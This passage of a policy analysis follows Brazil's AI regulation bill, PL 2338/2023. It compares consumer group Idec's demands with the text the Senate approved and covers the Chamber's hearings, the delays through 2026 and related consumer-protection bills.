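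Each sectoral regulator may also decide when firms in its field can make a lighter assessment. Data Privacy Brasil later asked the Chamber to remove sectoral regulators' power to set the procedure for impact assessments.

### Biometrics, open formats and the regulator

The April text prohibited real-time remote biometric identification in places open to the public, but Idec considered its exceptions so broad that they were almost the rule. It proposed deleting all of them. The December text has four:

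- criminal investigations, with a judge's prior authorisation
- searches for victims or missing people, and serious and imminent threats to life
- people caught committing a crime punishable by more than two years in prison
- the recapture of fugitives and the enforcement of arrest warrants and other court-ordered restrictions

Cameras used to find people with outstanding warrants have to scan everyone who passes. The exception for warrants could therefore support continuous surveillance, even though the text requires any use to be proportionate and strictly necessary. Pacheco's bill had no such exception and required both a specific federal law and a judge's authorisation.

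The prohibition would probably not apply to advertising panels like those ViaQuatro used in the São Paulo metro. The bill defines biometric identification as recognising features in order to identify an individual, and software that only sorts faces into male and female does not identify anyone. Pacheco's bill would have required the company to tell passengers about such sorting. Idec asked for that rule to be restored, but the rights chapter of the December text does not include it.

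Idec did better on open formats. The April text exempted systems based on open and free standards from the law, except for high-risk, general-purpose and generative systems. Idec warned that firms might choose open formats to escape responsibility, and that open systems, like proprietary ones, can produce bias and deepfakes. The December text removed the exemption but lets regulators simplify the rules for open formats that are not high-risk. Gomes rejected an amendment to restore an exemption.

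Idec had also complained that the April text did not say which authority would enforce the law. The December text names the data protection authority, the ANPD, which coordinates the sectoral regulators and directly regulates AI in any economic activity that has no regulator.

The provisions on public participation changed less. Idec thought consultations and hearings were a formality and asked for participatory governance throughout the law, but it didn't propose any wording. The December text requires public participation before regulators settle the high-risk list. Gomes refused to give business confederations seats in the regulatory system because the system's role was to coordinate public bodies, and the same reasoning would also exclude consumer associations. He did add a duty to hear the affected economic sectors before a new use is classified as high-risk, but no equivalent duty to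 hear affected people.

Idec wanted the bill to ban all autonomous weapons, instead of only those without meaningful human control. The December text bans them outright, but the law does not apply to systems developed and used solely for national defence, so the ban would matter mainly for the police.

### The last changes and the response to them

Industry opposition was strong in the final weeks. The Brazilian news outlet Brasil de Fato reported that the committee had earlier failed to hold the vote because of lobbying by technology companies and the national industry confederation, CNI, and resistance from the right. In another report, it named Google and Meta among the bill's opponents.

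The main concession concerned online platforms. On 3 December, Gomes removed the AI systems of internet applications from the high-risk list, calling the category too generic and citing freedom of expression. Two days later, he accepted an amendment by Senator Marcos Rogério he had just rejected. Under the amendment, only a specific law can regulate the circulation of online content where this may affect freedom of expression, including the use of AI to moderate or recommend content. People affected by a platform's recommendations therefore have no right to an explanation under Article 6.

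Data Privacy Brasil published its *Nota pública sobre votação do projeto de lei de Inteligência Artificial* (2024) on the day Gomes made the first of these changes. The organisation supported the 28 November text as an attempt to balance innovation and fundamental rights, despite setbacks for workers. It warned that industry was trying to delete the copyright chapter, exempt more development work from impact assessments and remove the rule on systems that manage people's attention online. The version the Senate passed kept an amended copyright chapter but dropped the rule on attention, so Data Privacy Brasil's support for the earlier text should not count as approval of that version.

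The table includes liability for completeness.

| Idec's demand | Approved text | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Strict and joint liability for all AI systems | Existing codes and special laws apply | Secured for consumers only |
| Detailed information before use | Information about interactions with any system, with no detailed list | Partly met |
| Explanation, contest and human review for every system | High-risk systems only | Partly met |
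| Return of Article 12 on discrimination | A right to non-discrimination for every system, without the old prohibition | Partly met |
| Indirect discrimination to cover individuals | Definition covers a person or groups | Met |
| Credit scoring as high-risk | Not listed; regulators may add it | Not met |
| Audits | A general principle and optional accreditation of outside bodies | Largely not met |
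| No exceptions for real-time biometric identification | Prohibition with four exceptions | Not met |
| No exemption for open formats | Law applies, with simpler rules possible below high risk | Largely met |
| A named regulator | ANPD, alongside sectoral regulators | Met |
| Participatory governance | Participation on the high-risk list, and in impact assessments where regulators require it | Partly met |
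| Complete ban on autonomous weapons | Ban, but national defence is outside the law | Partly met |
| Intellectual property subject to its social function | Protection without that condition | Not met |

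## The bill in the Chamber of Deputies

The Chamber can still meet the demands that the Senate refused, since deputies may amend any article. But because the bill began in the Senate, Article 65 of the Constitution requires an amended text to return there, where senators choose between the Chamber's changes and their own wording. Adding credit scoring to the high-risk list, for example, would need the approval of the Senate, which had already left it out. The Chamber had not voted on the bill twenty months after receiving it, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula prioriza regulação da IA e cotas no streaming* (2026).

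### The special committee's plan

The Chamber sent the bill to a special committee instead of having several permanent committees each examine it. The committee began work on 20 May 2025, with Deputy Luísa Canziani as chair and Deputy Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur, and met a week later to settle its programme. Its *Plano de Trabalho* (work plan) provides for hearings from June to September, followed by five regional seminars and an international one. Ribeiro was to finish his report by 25 November, and the committee was to debate and vote on it before the end of the year.

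The ten planned hearings covered regulatory models, fundamental rights, governance, competitiveness, infrastructure, copyright and public services. None was about consumer protection or civil liability, the subject of Idec's main demand, although both Senate committees had discussed liability at a hearing. Speakers could still raise liability at hearings on other topics.

The plan also listed the kinds of guests for each subject, and included civil society for every subject except AI in public services and critical infrastructure. This omission is odd because someone who objects to a city government's AI system usually can't go to a different city government.

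### Who spoke at the hearings

The committee held eleven hearings with outside guests between 10 June and 30 September 2025. *Audiências públicas da Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (Rodrigues, Novoa and Mendonça, 2025), written for Data Privacy Brasil, reports that 33.1% of the speakers came from the private sector, 27.7% from government, 21.6% from civil society and 15% from the technical and scientific community.

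The researchers followed the hearings live, and from 2 July they also checked their notes against the Chamber's minutes. They assigned each speaker to one sector, using the affiliation on the guest list. They left out the later seminars and the meeting of 27 May, where only committee members took part.

The four shares add up to 97.4%. The first three are averages of the percentages for the eleven hearings, and the same calculation for the technical and scientific community gives 17.6%, which brings the total to 100%. The published 15% is therefore probably a mistake. Averaging also gives a hearing with five speakers the same weight as one with eight, but this makes little difference. Of the 71 speakers listed across the hearings, 34% came from the private sector and 20% from civil society.

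| Subject | Hearings | Private sector | Government | Civil society | Technical and scientific |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts and regulatory models | 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Fundamental rights | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Governance | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Competitiveness | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Infrastructure and supervised testing | 2 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Generative AI and copyright | 2 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
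| Public services and critical infrastructure | 2 | 3 | 7 | 1 | 4 |

Civil society had no speaker at the three hearings on competitiveness, infrastructure and supervised testing. Supervised testing matters to consumers because firms may try out unproven systems on them. The plan had set aside two hearings for fundamental rights, but according to the researchers' record, the committee used one for a second discussion of regulatory models.

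How groups are divided between civil society and the private sector matters more than how the averages are calculated. Rodrigues and colleagues generally counted industry associations as private, even formally non-profit ones. They acknowledge that some cases are unclear, and they did not assess whether each group that described itself as civil society belonged in that category.

Some of their classifications are debatable. They counted Pró-Música Brasil, which represents record companies, and SNEL, which represents book publishers, as civil society. They listed Conexis Brasil, the association of telecoms operators, as private in one place and as civil society in another. The Conexis representative was the only "civil society" speaker at the two hearings on public services. Counting these three speakers as private sector would raise that sector's share to 38% and lower civil society's to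 about 15%.

Data Privacy Brasil has a stake in the bill, and one of its directors, Bruno Bioni, spoke on 10 June. But its researchers published the speakers' names and affiliations, so readers who disagree with the classification can redo the count.

### Idec's absence

Neither Idec nor any other consumer association appears in the list of speakers. The closest to a consumer association were Ibrac, the institute that had also spoken in the Senate, and Instituto Alana, which works on children's rights. Both spoke at the 8 July hearing on fundamental rights.

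Some speakers had positions close to Idec's. Laura Schertel Mendes, who drafted the jurists' text, spoke on 10 June, and Paula Guedes spoke a week later for the free-expression organisation Artigo 19. Speakers also raised consumer problems, citing abusive commercial practices and algorithmic discrimination as examples of harm.

Idec's absence probably mattered most on 6 August, when the committee discussed governance. The Central Bank, the banking federation Febraban and the insurers' confederation CNseg sent speakers. The only speaker from civil society came from ITS Rio, a technology research institute. Banks and their regulator could tell deputies how the law should treat AI in finance, but no organisation was there to speak for borrowers.

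It is unclear whether any deputy proposed Idec as a guest or whether Idec sent the committee written comments. Idec's position on the text now before the Chamber is also uncertain. Its May 2024 submission predates Articles 35 to 39, so it does not show how much of them Idec would accept.

### Proposals that affect Idec's demands

Some speakers wanted separate rules for foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other firms build products. They compared the model to an engine and the finished system to a car. Clear duties for the model's developer could make it easier for a shop that uses a chatbot to recover its losses from that developer. But if each firm were responsible only for its own part of the system, a victim would have to find out which part had failed.

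Business speakers asked for a safe harbour, under which the law would presume that a firm complies if it follows recognised technical standards and international good practice. That presumption could serve as evidence of care where liability depends on fault, but it would help a firm much less under strict liability. A safe harbour could therefore matter much more to a rejected job applicant than to a bank's customer.

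Another proposal was to class AI in public services as high-risk only where it acts with a high degree of autonomy. This would spare small municipalities some paperwork. It would also let public bodies avoid the high-risk rules by having an official sign off every result, even if that official never disagreed with the system. People affected by those results could then lose the rights to an explanation and human review, which the Senate reserved for high-risk systems.

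Support for impact assessments was more encouraging for Idec's side. Rodrigues and colleagues found that academic speakers largely agreed on the need for these assessments, data governance and ways to hold firms to account. Other speakers warned that too much protection of rights could hold back innovation.

The regional seminars began on 10 October 2025. Canziani said they would cover successful uses of AI in Brazil. That format suits companies and state governments with projects to present, but it is a poor way to hear from people harmed by AI systems.

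### Ribeiro's report and the postponed vote

In October 2025, Rodrigues and colleagues expected the committee's final report that December. Ribeiro was still writing it the following June.

In an interview on the weekend of 6 and 7 June 2026, Hugo Motta, the president of the Chamber, said he wanted the committee to vote by 9 June and the full Chamber by the end of the month, according to PB Agora's *Hugo prevê votar regulamentação da IA até o final de junho* (2026). He also said that freedom could go together with some form of *responsabilização*. The word can mean anything from a duty to compensate victims to a regulator's fines, so it is unclear from this remark which liability rule he would support.

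Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana* reports that on 9 June, Motta ruled out a vote that week because Ribeiro had not finished. Motta also made progress on the bill depend on talks with the Senate, according to Lins (2026) in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*. This is a sensible precaution because senators could otherwise discard the Chamber's work. It also makes large departures from the Senate's text less likely, including those Idec would want.

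That month, Ribeiro ruled out putting incentives for data-centre investment in the AI bill, as Sobreira (2026) reports in *Relator do PL da IA pede prioridade para projeto que incentiva investimentos*. Data centres had been a prominent subject at the hearings, and he asked Congress to give priority to a separate bill containing the incentives.

By mid-July, Congress had put off the vote until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). Ribeiro was still the rapporteur in late August, during the campaign, according to PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026).

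No draft of his report appears to be public, so there is no Chamber wording on liability, rights or impact assessments to compare with the Senate's. The text the Senate approved in December 2024 remains the best guide to what the law might contain.

### A separate bill for consumers

While PL 2338/2023 was pending, another bill took up several of Idec's concerns. On 23 June 2026, the Chamber's science, technology and innovation committee approved a substitute text by Deputy David Soares. It combines PL 4.089/2024 with PL 5.441/2025 and PL 6.586/2025, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026).

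Under this text, companies must tell consumers clearly when they are dealing with an AI system or receiving AI-generated content. Companies must also explain in accessible language what their algorithms are for and how they may affect the user. The text requires more than the Senate's general right to information about interactions with AI, but less than the detailed list in Pacheco's original bill.

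The rules on automated decisions come closest to what Idec wanted. A consumer may ask which criteria a company used, contest the decision and have a person review it. TeleSíntese gives credit analysis and support for medical diagnosis as examples. The medical example suggests that these rights may apply even when a professional makes the final decision, which Article 20 of the LGPD leaves unclear.

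This bill would do more than the Senate's for a borrower whose postcode counted against her. She could ask the bank for its criteria and request human review, whether or not regulators classed credit scoring as high-risk. The bank could still withhold trade secrets, so how much it had to disclose would depend on how broadly a court or regulator interpreted that exception.

Consumers could also ask companies to delete their personal data from databases used to train or run AI systems. Information in the credit system would be exempt if its use complies with the Consumer Code and the LGPD. Some exemption is reasonable, because borrowers could otherwise erase their missed payments. But a broad exemption might also let lenders keep data such as postcodes, which are much weaker evidence of whether a particular person repays debts.

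The text bans AI systems that produce discriminatory results based on characteristics such as race, sex and age. This resembles the old Article 12, which Idec had asked the Senate to restore. Mann (2026) reports in *Brazil Advances AI Consumer Protection Rules With Real Teeth* that companies would also have to audit their systems for bias. Idec had asked for such audits, which the Senate's text does not generally require.

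From Idec's point of view, the consumer bill's main weakness is that it protects only consumers. It would not help a job applicant rejected by a screening tool or a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car. It could therefore supplement PL 2338/2023 but not replace it. It is unclear whether Idec backed the consumer bill. One committee has approved the bill, but it must still get through the rest of the Chamber's procedure and then the Senate.

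A third proposal, PL 2668/2025, would create another general framework for AI. The Chamber's communication committee approved it in August 2026, and three more committees must examine it before it reaches the floor, according to an O Globo article in GDA's *Brasil foca mais em risco imediato do que no ‘existencial’*. The bill would require periodic audits and impact assessments for high-risk systems, and is stricter on audits than the Senate's text. Independent bodies or the company's own specialised teams could carry them out.

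### The position in December 2026

On 1 October 2026, PL 2338/2023 was still under discussion in the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). After the elections, the federal government made AI regulation one of its year-end priorities, Jornal de Brasília reported on 19 November. The bill was still waiting for a vote at that time.

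On 3 December, Motta announced three weeks of intensive voting to clear pending business and approve the 2027 budget (Grandi, 2026, *Motta anuncia esforço concentrado na Câmara para encerrar votações do ano*). *As prioridades de Hugo Motta na Câmara até o fim de 2026* (Panho, 2026) also describes a push to deal with key items before the recess. It is unclear whether the AI bill is one of them.

If the Chamber does not vote on the bill before the deputies elected in October take office in February 2027, the decision will fall to them. Under the Chamber's rules, a bill from the Senate carries over to the next legislature, but special committees end with the current one. The new Chamber would have to set up another committee or bring the bill to the floor another way, and it might choose a different rapporteur.

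The delay makes little difference to consumers on liability, since the Consumer Code already covers them. People outside consumer relationships do not yet have the binding rule on the burden of proof, and neither group has the new rights in high-risk cases.
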